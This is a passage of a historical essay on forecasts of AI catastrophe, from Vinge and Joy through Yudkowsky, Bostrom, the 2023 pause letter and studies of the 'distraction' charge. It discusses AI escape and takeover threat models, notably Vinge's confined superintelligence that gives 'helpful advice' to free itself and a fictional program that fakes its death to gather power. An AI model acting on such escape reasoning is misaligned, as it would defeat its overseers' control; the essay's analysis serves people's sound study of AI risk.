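The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. A forecaster can keep repeating "within thirty years" without ever having to admit a mistake. Vinge accepted the point and named calendar years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

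Vinge's two statements have different end dates. Thirty years from 1993 ran out in 2023, and by then nobody had built a machine that most people would call generally superhuman. Vinge predicted only the technological means in his abstract, so it is debatable whether that forecast failed. His window is clearer, and in October 2026 it still had about four years to run.

Vinge relied mainly on the steady growth of computing power. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the raw power of the brain between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons do much more computing than people generally believed, in which case the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen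 months, a thousandfold gap takes fifteen years to close and a ten-billionfold gap takes fifty. Computers could therefore match the brain in 2007 or in 2042, depending on how much computing a single neuron does, which nobody knew.

Vinge also wrote that if he was wrong, he would expect hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Computing power kept growing. But he expected the software to arrive only after many false starts, and after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains, and he had no trend for estimating how long that would take.

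### Why he thought nobody could stop it

Vinge believed that if the Singularity was possible, it would happen. He argued that even if every government feared it, advances in automation would bring such economic and military advantages that forbidding these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This is a serious objection to a ban in one country, but a weaker one to a treaty under which governments inspect one another's laboratories. He did not discuss such a treaty, and his only examples of laws against thinking machines came from fiction.

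He also disagreed with Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised nanotechnology, the idea of building machines atom by atom. Drexler thought that people could physically confine a superintelligence, or build rules into it, and then safely examine and use its results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with a limited line of communication to masters who thought a million times more slowly, so that ten years for the prisoners would be about five minutes for the masters. He argued that the prisoners could surely, over some years of their own time, think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

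Wiener had already warned that a fast machine could outrun its operators. Vinge added a machine that wants to escape, but he did not explain why it would, and assumed that it would mind confinement as a person would. Its owners could also protect themselves by accepting only answers that they can check slowly, such as mathematical proofs. But that would make the machine much less useful, and they would be competing with people who took more of its advice. Vinge similarly thought that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would produce an inferior machine, so competition would favour dangerous machines.

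Vinge asked how bad the post-human era might be and answered "pretty bad". He considered physical extinction one possibility, though perhaps not the most frightening, given how people treat animals. His dates were only for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and he did not give a probability for extinction or describe how it would happen.

Vinge asked for more research on what he called intelligence amplification, which included better links between people and computers, as well as chess tournaments open to human-computer teams. He had hoped that people who became superhuman themselves would be safer than a separate machine. By the end of the essay he was unsure of this, because humans have a long evolutionary history of deadly competition and a mind built from scratch might be more benign.

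### Joy's proposal to give up the research

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a much larger readership in April 2000 with *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in *Wired*. Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He traced his unease to meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, after both had spoken at a conference. The technologies worried him because their products might copy themselves, and because a small group with the right knowledge could use them without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require.

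Joy's date, like Vinge's, came from computing power. In an October 1999 talk, *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, Joy said that by 2029 engineers should be able to build, in quantity, computers a million times more powerful than personal computers. A million is about twenty doublings, so he was assuming one doubling every eighteen months for thirty years. Checking that forecast in 2029 would not settle whether anyone would use the hardware to build a machine that could replace people.

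Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that people would voluntarily give up research in the most dangerous areas. Dixon wrote in *Manifest Technology* that the article had made Joy "the front man on this issue" and reported that he went on to make his case in further articles and talks. Turing, Wiener and Good had not asked for a halt, and Butler may not have been serious when he called for the machines to be destroyed. Joy was serious about relinquishment, and he was a leading figure in the industry he wanted to restrain.

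Replies came quickly. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, published in May 2000 on Extropy.org, a site for enthusiasts of radical technology, called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic and complained that he was ignorant of earlier thinking about future technologies. The complaint about ignorance has no bearing on whether he was right, but the charge that relinquishment was unrealistic is essentially Vinge's argument from competition. Joy's best answer was that the United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally, and an international convention against them had followed in 1972. But the Soviet Union signed that convention and secretly kept a large programme going, as Vinge would have predicted. Biological weapons also had little commercial value, whereas companies expected to make a great deal of money from better computers.

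Another critic, who had worked in AI, argued in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* that nobody can say when AI will arrive. The critic borrowed Drexler's distinction between new engineering, which people can predict fairly safely, and new science, which they cannot, and classed understanding intelligence as new science. If this is right, it counts against Vinge's window and any forecast of AI based on hardware trends, and equally against confidence that AI is far away.

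No government adopted relinquishment for AI.

### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

Eliezer Yudkowsky later became the best-known person warning that AI would kill everyone, but he began by trying to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 mailing-list post, he recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library and reading that human history would reach a point where "extrapolation breaks down". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he had found his life's work.

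A few months later, at 17, he published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". He announced it on 18 November in a message titled *Sites*, saying that it included an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996).

The blog post *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity* reproduces the passage of the essay that predicts a date. Yudkowsky started from the rule that computing speed doubles every two years, and asked what would happen when AI systems did the research. If each doubling takes the AI researchers two years of their own time and makes them run twice as fast, the intervals halve each time and the whole series fits into four years, as in the fast version of Good's intelligence explosion. He compared the growth of computing speed with an estimate of the brain's processing power and concluded that "the numbers match in: 2021". He added, "But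 personally, I'd like to do it sooner."

On the most natural reading, computers would match the brain in 2021 and the series would end around 2025. That assumes a program as clever as a person would be ready when the hardware arrived, which Vinge had thought unlikely. It also assumes that only thinking slows chip design, but engineers also have to build factories and wait for experiments, and thinking faster does not shorten the wait.

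In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed an institute that would build a seed AI, a program less intelligent than a person at first but able to redesign itself repeatedly until it was more intelligent. He also moved his date earlier, writing that the target date "should be set at 2010, with 2005 being preferable". This was his estimate of the deadline for getting AI working before more destructive technologies arrived, and he stated that it was "not the most likely date".

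Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology. He estimated when it, AI and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) would each arrive if progress continued at its current rate and nobody intervened. *Wired* had quoted Drexler in 1995 as expecting nanotechnology in 2015. Yudkowsky first gave it even odds of arriving by 2012, then moved the date to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. Nanotechnology would therefore come first by about ten years, which he believed would be fatal. He expected many powerful organisations to rush to develop nanotechnological weapons and use them for blackmail or attack. He thought that nuclear weapons had built-in limits that made nuclear war unlikely during the Cold War, and that the new weapons would lack them. Most people would probably die, and perhaps all life in the Solar System would be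 destroyed. "To avoid losing," he wrote, "we need to outrace nanotechnology."

He chose AI over uploading because he thought that money and effort could speed AI up by ten years but could not speed uploading up by thirty. He also wanted somebody to design survival stations in space in case nanotechnology arrived first anyway. He admitted that he found it difficult to picture how the world would descend into chaos, step by step, and that he could find no account of the stages the technology would go through. He still projected that, without intervention, nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world.

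The plan is startling given Yudkowsky's later views. He wanted to be ready to oppose any regulation of AI and to evade it if it passed, and he mentioned Australia and China as places the project might move. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the institute's directors lost their nerve when the AI was almost ready to run, or demanded that the engineers build safety laws into it. He thought the decision should belong to whoever understood the machine best, since that person was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal". He also held that nobody could "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get".

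Yudkowsky's conclusion depended on comparing two risks. Let *n* be the chance that everyone dies if nanotechnology comes first, and *q* the chance that everyone dies if AI comes first. If survival is all that matters, hurrying AI makes sense only when *q* is smaller than *n*. If *n* is 50 per cent and *q* is 5 per cent, each year of delay in building AI is dangerous because nanotechnology might come first. If *q* is instead 90 per cent, it would be safer for nanotechnology to come first. In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote at length about *n* and gave very little attention to *q*.

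### From building it to fearing it

Yudkowsky and his backers founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. It soon dropped much of the plan, including his idea that volunteers around the world would develop the software in the open. He now thought that a small private team might build a seed AI with fewer resources than he had supposed. He said that the Institute would like to finish "in 2008 or so", and that with a hundred million dollars a year he would have a reasonable chance of finishing in 2005. He insisted that these were targets and not projections, but he also said that his real guess for the Singularity had once been around 2008 to 2015.

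Over the next few years Yudkowsky changed his mind about *q*. In autobiographical essays of 2008 he recalled having assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and then do it. If that were true, its builders would not need to choose its goals, and interference by nervous directors could only make things worse. He came to believe that a machine could be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, so it would probably destroy its builders unless they found a way to give it a good one. This is a much more pessimistic version of the problem Wiener had found in the bottle factory.

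The Institute's purpose changed along with Yudkowsky's views. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The Institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky still expected self-improving machines to determine humanity's fate, but he had changed his view of whether people would survive them.

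Yudkowsky also dropped the date from his warning. He had set the deadline of 2005 to 2010 because AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, and that reason disappeared once he saw AI itself as the danger. In a later Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he spoke of "an unknown deadline". Elsewhere he argued that the arrival of AGI depends on several factors, and that only one of them, computing power, follows a trend that can be extrapolated. The same objection applies to his own calculated date of 2021.

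Neither a seed AI nor the nanotechnological weapons that were supposed to set the deadline had appeared by 2010. The date was wrong both as a forecast of AI and as a deadline, since humanity survived without building a seed AI first.

### How much the early misses should count

The early forecasts became an issue again in 2022, when Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", a LessWrong post in which he despaired of humanity's chances. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum with *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), arguing that people should be wary of deferring to Yudkowsky on the size of the risk. He described Yudkowsky's record of forecasting technological risk as fairly mixed at best and thought that Yudkowsky tended to state dramatic views too confidently. He added that Yudkowsky's arguments still deserved serious attention.

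Garfinkel offered three main examples:

- Yudkowsky had predicted that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction.
- He had predicted that his own team could develop AGI before 2010.
- He had been highly confident that AI progress would come in a sudden leap, in one place, and without much computing power.

Defenders replied that Yudkowsky had been very young when he made the first two predictions and had long since disowned them. He had told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'". They also thought it unfair to count his misses but not what he had got right, such as taking AI risk seriously when hardly anyone else did.

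The complaint about selection has some force. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes fifteen predictions, each with 80 per cent confidence, will still get about three wrong, and a critic who lists only those three will make him look hopeless. If he had made only those three predictions, and they were independent, the probability of missing them all would be less than 1 per cent. A list of misses can therefore show that a forecaster is fallible, but to judge how fallible, someone must also count the hits. That is hard to do for Yudkowsky, because many of his claims had no date or probability.

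The first two examples are not independent either. Yudkowsky set his target for AI at 2010 because he expected nanotechnology by then, so one bad estimate accounts for much of both. He expected AI in 2020 without intervention, so it would be wrong to quote the plan as simply a forecast of AGI by 2010. Even so, he thought that his small group had a realistic chance of building a superhuman mind within about a decade, and his own guess of 2008 to 2015 proved wrong.

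His youth is a good excuse for the essay he wrote at 17 and a fair one for the plan he wrote at about 20. He also deserves credit for disowning his old views, since that meant giving up an ambition he had planned to devote his life to. But the change makes his confidence harder to trust, because within a few years he went from being sure that people must build superintelligence quickly to being sure that building it would probably be a disaster, and at least one of those judgements was badly wrong.

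Some commenters thought Garfinkel had asked the wrong question. They agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but suggested correcting for that and taking the corrected view seriously. One imagined that his probabilities on his biggest claims were twice as high as they should be. That would be a serious fault in a forecaster, but someone deciding which research to fund might still learn more from his reasons than from a better-calibrated person with fewer ideas. The corrected risk might also still be worrying, since half of a 90 per cent chance of extinction is 45 per cent.

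After the discussion of *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel posted reflections saying that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. He stood by other parts of the post.

The record supports giving little weight to Yudkowsky's dates and treating his high probabilities with caution. It does not refute his later argument about machines with the wrong goals, because he set the dates before he made that argument.

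Garfinkel's third example is the most damaging. Yudkowsky defended the idea of a sudden, local leap in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, when he was 29 and already feared AI, so neither his youth nor his disavowal excuses it. Since then, several companies have stayed close together at the front of the field, and they have needed enormous computing power to stay there. A sudden leap could still come later, and that possibility matters to his warning because people would have much less time to notice and correct a mistake if one project pulled far ahead within days.

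## From Bostrom's book to the 2023 statement on extinction

### A lineage without its forecasts

By 2012 Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute had been warning about AI for about a decade. The only other large research institute concerned mainly with existential risk was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. In March 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute and posted on LessWrong as lukeprog, published his timeline of early ideas about catastrophe from AI, running from Butler in 1863 to Vinge in 1993.

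The timeline listed Turing, Good and Vinge alongside writers few readers would have connected with them. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots follow an order to guard men from harm so strictly that they lobotomise people who resist. A writer named Cade argued in 1966 that the major nations would have to hand control to superior machines or be dominated by countries that had already done so. In Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program fakes its own death to gather power in secret.

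Wei Dai, another regular on the site, doubted that the post had been worth writing, since knowing who first had an idea does little to help anyone decide what to do now. Muehlhauser replied that the history would show how many people had been involved, reduce "unwarranted hero worship", and help readers estimate how often people reach such conclusions independently. He had also thought there was a remote chance of finding a good forgotten idea, but he found none. Another reader suggested that the post could at least show casual visitors that publications on the subject went back many decades.

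The timeline is weaker evidence of independent discovery than its length suggests, because Turing had read Butler, Good had worked with Turing, and Vinge took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good. A better candidate for independent discovery is the mathematician John von Neumann, who said in lectures in 1949 that machines above a certain level of complexity could build machines more complex than themselves, in a process that might become "explosive".

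Muehlhauser also left out predictions of when AI would arrive, because he was collecting arguments about catastrophe. His timeline therefore includes Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but not Good's guess that AI would arrive in 1978. A newcomer who first read about the early writers in this timeline would learn that they had seen the danger, but not that some had expected it much too soon.

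### Bostrom's undated warning

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. In May 2013 lukeprog was 75 per cent confident that it would be on sale between October 2013 and April 2014. By September he had changed the range to between March 2014 and June 2015, and he blamed most of the delay on the publisher.

Bostrom was more cautious about machines. He wrote in his preface that his argument did not depend on AI being close to a breakthrough, and that nobody could predict the date with any precision. He thought it somewhat likely that superintelligence would arrive this century. He also made fun of forecasters who, since the 1940s, had kept predicting intelligent machines in about twenty years. Twenty years, he observed, is near enough to attract attention, far enough away for the necessary breakthroughs to seem possible, and perhaps about as long as the forecaster's remaining career.

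Bostrom distinguished the wait until machines match people from the takeoff, the period in which they would go from matching people to far surpassing them. His argument depends on the length of the takeoff, so he did not need to give a date for its start. If the takeoff lasts six months, governments will have six months to react, whether it starts in 2030 or 2090. They would need a way to control the machine before the takeoff started, and a later start would help only if somebody used the extra years to find one.

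Bostrom defined the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort going into improving it, which he called optimisation power, divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he called recalcitrance. Once the system does most of the work on itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. Suppose its intelligence first doubles in six months. If further improvements stay equally difficult, it will keep doubling every six months and become a thousand times more capable in five years. If the difficulty rises in proportion to its intelligence, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out, and the same gain takes about 500 years. Good had skipped this question when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff, lasting decades or longer, was the least likely kind, but he had no measurements of recalcitrance to confirm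 this. A slow takeoff would give people time to make mistakes with weaker machines and learn from them, so his warning, which gave no date, is much weaker if takeoff is slow.

Bostrom opened the book with an unfinished fable. Some sparrows decide that an owl's help would make their lives easier, and most of them fly off to look for an owl's egg. One objects that they should first learn how to tame an owl, and a few stay behind to try. They find this extremely hard without an owl to practise on, and fear the others may come back with an egg before they succeed. He dedicated the book to the sparrow who objected. The fable illustrates both his case for starting early and the main difficulty with doing so.

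Elon Musk recommended the book that August and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded the year before, published an open letter calling for more research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial". An attached list of research topics ranged from law and employment to keeping control of very capable systems. The letter named no date, did not mention extinction and did not ask anyone to stop developing AI. Its signatories included Stephen Hawking, Musk, Stuart Russell (a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook), Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who later became a prominent critic of extinction warnings. A company could agree to everything in the letter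 without changing what it was building, which helps explain why such varied people supported it. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, disagreed that anyone needed to work on the problem yet. He said in 2015 that there might be killer robots in the far future, but that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He was claiming both that the danger is far away and that nobody can do anything useful about it yet, and the first claim could be true even if the second is false.

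Russell answered that the comparison left out the fact that companies and governments were already spending heavily to build machines as intelligent as people. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) reports another of Russell's arguments, that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it at once.

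Russell's reply is a good answer to the claim that distance alone justifies waiting. But his alien analogy makes the case look easier than it is, because the astronomers in his story have seen the ship and know when it will land. In 2015 nobody knew when AGI would come, or whether it would have much in common with the systems researchers could then study. A defender of Ng could therefore accept that people should prepare for the aliens and still doubt that anybody knew how to prepare for AGI.

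Researchers soon began to give examples of work they could do. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, a group of them published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", described there as a landmark paper, in 2016. Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, opened the same year. It was still uncertain whether this work would help with a superintelligence, but the claim that nothing could be done yet had become harder to defend.

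### The smoke-filled room

People who are waiting for AGI to come closer before they act need some way to know when it has. In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that they would never get a sign they all accepted. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, compared with only 10 per cent for students sitting with two actors told to look unconcerned. In five of the eight groups of three ordinary students they also tested, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

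In groups of three students, somebody responded in only three groups out of eight. If each student had acted as a lone student did, at least one would have responded in about 98 per cent of groups (1 − 0.25³). Yudkowsky attributed this to each student trying to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and seeing only other people trying to look calm.

Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm ends this standoff by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. It has this effect even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. He thought that people who proposed to wait for clearer signs of AGI were expecting an alarm of this kind, and he predicted that none would come before "an actual running AGI".

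He gave several reasons:

- Even the people closest to an invention misjudge its date. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in two. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one.
- Each success in AI can be explained away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned partly that machines had improved and partly that chess was easier than they had thought.
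- Leading researchers had said they would believe AGI was close once they could see how to build it or no longer found their work difficult. Those conditions would hold only when it was nearly finished, if then.

Yudkowsky also described a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them made tentative suggestions, one of which was a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them. He concluded that the panel's confidence about the distant future did not come from any model of how the field would progress.

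This is a persuasive argument against confidence that AGI is decades away, but it applies equally to confidence that AGI is near. Wright and Fermi were too pessimistic, but Good was too optimistic, and so was Yudkowsky when he hoped to build a superintelligence by 2010. He accepted this and wrote that he was not claiming AGI was imminent. But if nobody can tell how close AGI is, the essay's advice would have been the same in 1965, when there was almost nothing useful to do. It was better advice in 2017 because researchers had proposed work they could start on, and Yudkowsky mentioned three papers as examples.

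Grace (2021), a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, objected that fire alarms do not work as Yudkowsky described. In one filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was ringing. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in England, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly been unwilling to leave before finishing their meals or paying. Grace agreed that fear of embarrassment makes people act too slowly, but did not think it stops them from acting. She thought people normally come to act on a danger as evidence accumulates, discussion spreads, and a few people risk looking silly by raising the problem early. She wanted people to correct for their bias towards looking calm, without assuming that the world would otherwise do nothing until the end.

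A supporter of Yudkowsky could accept all this but reply that the lack of alarms for most dangers is bad news, because it leaves people with few ways of creating common knowledge when they need it. The disagreement is then about whether the slower process Grace described is fast enough, which depends on how long before AGI the warning signs appear. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni expected particular achievements to act as canaries in the mine and give plenty of notice. The Effective Altruism Forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* points out that if AGI follows soon after the canaries collapse, people ought to worry much sooner.

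### Ten weeks in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. In his essay, Yudkowsky had imagined that even in the last years or months before AGI, sceptics would protest that no AI could hold a sensible conversation. Anyone with an internet connection could now have such a conversation with an AI, but people still disagreed about what that meant.

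On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute published its second famous letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, though work on existing systems could continue. It asked for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included every important developer, and called on governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to enforce them. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

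The letter warned of dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might "outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but gave no dates for them. Its urgency came from the claim that the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems they could not understand or control. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit how fast they grew, and the letter said, "That point is now."

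More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Fortune (2023) reported the letter a week later, and the count eventually passed 31,000. Musk and Russell, who had signed in 2015, signed again. Other signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Gary Marcus. The count is only a rough guide to support for the letter. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the organisers acknowledged that not every signatory fully agreed with them. They also said that pranksters had added false names after the letter leaked, and that they had since checked the most prominent names.

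Fortune noted that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. Nor did it explain why six months would be enough. If alignment needs many years of research, six months would be enough to write some rules but not to solve the problem. Yudkowsky refused to sign for roughly this reason, saying that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. Tegmark later told the news site Semafor that he had never expected an immediate pause (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). He thought that many people were anxious about AI but afraid of being called "Luddite scaremongers", and his main goal was to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

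Tegmark was therefore trying to do what Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm does, by having well-known people risk embarrassment in public, as Grace had described. It worked better than Yudkowsky's essay suggested it would. Yudkowsky had predicted that any general panic would follow a Hollywood film and concern fairly trivial dangers, but this one followed a real advance in AI, and people were soon discussing extinction. He was right, however, that experts would keep disputing the signs.

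On 1 May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research had helped make systems like ChatGPT possible, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. A few days later he guessed 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". Hinton had not signed the March letter. His change of mind attracted attention because he knew the technology as well as anyone and had no history of warning about it. However, knowing how neural networks work does not make a person good at predicting when they will surpass people.

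The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the shortest of the warnings on 30 May. The center wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as "pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

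None of those three executives had signed the call for a pause. The statement contained no date, no account of how extinction would happen and no request for anyone in particular to act, so they could sign it without slowing down. Its brevity also allowed people who disagreed about all of those things to sign it. After May 2023, no one could reasonably claim that only outsiders took the danger seriously. But the signatures showed only that these people thought the risk deserved priority, which a one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction within the century would be enough to justify.

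### When the six months ended

The six months ended in September 2023 without a pause. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work on advanced AI was still moving ahead rapidly. OpenAI had moved on to newer models, and companies such as Meta and Amazon had put more resources into AI. Gizmodo compared the supposed pause to a starting gun.

In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), the Future of Life Institute emphasized what had changed outside the companies, including hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law and polls showing widespread concern. It now asked governments to register large accumulations of computing power, audit AI systems and license the most dangerous ones. Marcus, who contributed a comment, complained of "lots of photo opportunities,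 but not enough action" and pointed out that no new laws had passed.

It is hard to know how much of this the letter caused. The European Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021, and ChatGPT would have alarmed many people without the letter. Tegmark's claim that the letter made politicians more comfortable asking about the subject is plausible, and Axios also thought it had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. Reid Hoffman, who had co-founded the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had done harm. He told Axios that the organisers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers whose cooperation they needed. Developers did not pause, so Hoffman may have been right about the letter's effect on them, even if it succeeded with the public.

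Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, no longer spoke of a six-month pause. He told Axios that an international summit in Britain that November was the best hope for "slowing down" AI. He dismissed companies' voluntary promises to the White House as "not nearly up to the task". He hoped that the United States would pass legislation in 2024, but Congress passed no such law that year.

In the interview, Tegmark explained why the matter had become urgent. He said that people who used to call these dangers long-term were starting to drop the label. Leaders of AI companies and senior researchers who had once said AGI was decades away were now telling him two years, or even one. He said he did not know when it would come. By September 2025, two years after the interview, no company had a system that experts generally accepted as AGI. The shift from "start early" to "act now" was therefore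 partly a response to real progress and partly to forecasts that were too short.

Tegmark and Russell also drew on the early warnings that Muehlhauser had collected. Tegmark said that nobody had convincingly refuted Turing's 1951 argument that people would lose control to machines that outsmarted them. Russell wrote that AI researchers and governments had ignored Turing's warning. He had once expressed his frustration by inventing an email in which an alien civilisation announces that it will soon arrive, and humanity sends an out-of-office reply. After the pause letter, he wrote, humanity had returned to the office and read the email. Both men gave Turing too much credit, since he never explained why cleverer machines would take control. The argument Tegmark wanted people to refute came mostly from Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

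### The charge of distraction

Many critics thought the campaign had drawn too much attention to extinction. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses risk, quotes the editors' view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". A week later *The Washington Post* described extinction by AI as "a purely hypothetical risk" that came from the fringes of tech culture. Critics worried that biased software, deepfake pornography and misinformation were already hurting people, and that talk of extinction would draw attention away from these harms.

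Some critics thought the companies wanted this to happen. A writer in Undark asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that AI's builders find it much easier to discuss a hypothetical threat than to deal with the harm their products do now. That is a fair reason to distrust executives who sign a statement and then carry on as before, but it is a poor explanation of the warning as a whole, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been making it for years without an AI product to sell, and Hinton gave up a job at Google to make it.

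The complaint that fear of extinction distracts from AI's present problems dates back to at least 2016, when the researchers Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo published an early form of it in *Nature*. A year later Yudkowsky predicted that even on the eve of AGI, the heads of AI laboratories would be telling people not to let extinction distract them from problems such as bias in software that approves loans. Critics said very similar things in 2023, but some were already saying them when he wrote, so he deserves only modest credit for the forecast.

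Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms, another read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and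 how serious it would be.

The headlines about extinction raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. They mostly did not lower concern about immediate harms, which they should have done if the distraction charge were right. In the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, perhaps because alarming news about AI makes people more suspicious of it in general. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

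One contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of the threshold (*p* = 0.051). When they tested for it again in the third and largest experiment, they found a small difference in the opposite direction, consistent with no effect, so the earlier drop was probably due to chance.

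The experiments are good evidence that reading a few stories about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about the effect of reading such stories for years, since participants gave their ratings after one short exposure. The critics also worried about how legislatures spend their time and how funders spend their money. A person can rate both kinds of danger as serious, but legislatures and funders have limited time and money to divide between them. Testing whether extinction displaced other problems in lawmaking and funding would require comparing hearings, bills and grants from before and after the spring of 2023.

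## How AI safety researchers argued over treating AI as an emergency

Members of the AI safety community had been reading about extinction for years, whereas Hoes and Gilardi's participants read about it for a few minutes. Some had changed careers, put off having children or worked themselves to exhaustion because they thought AGI might be near. In 2022, before ChatGPT brought the subject to a wider public, members of the community argued at length about whether these responses made sense.

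### Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity"

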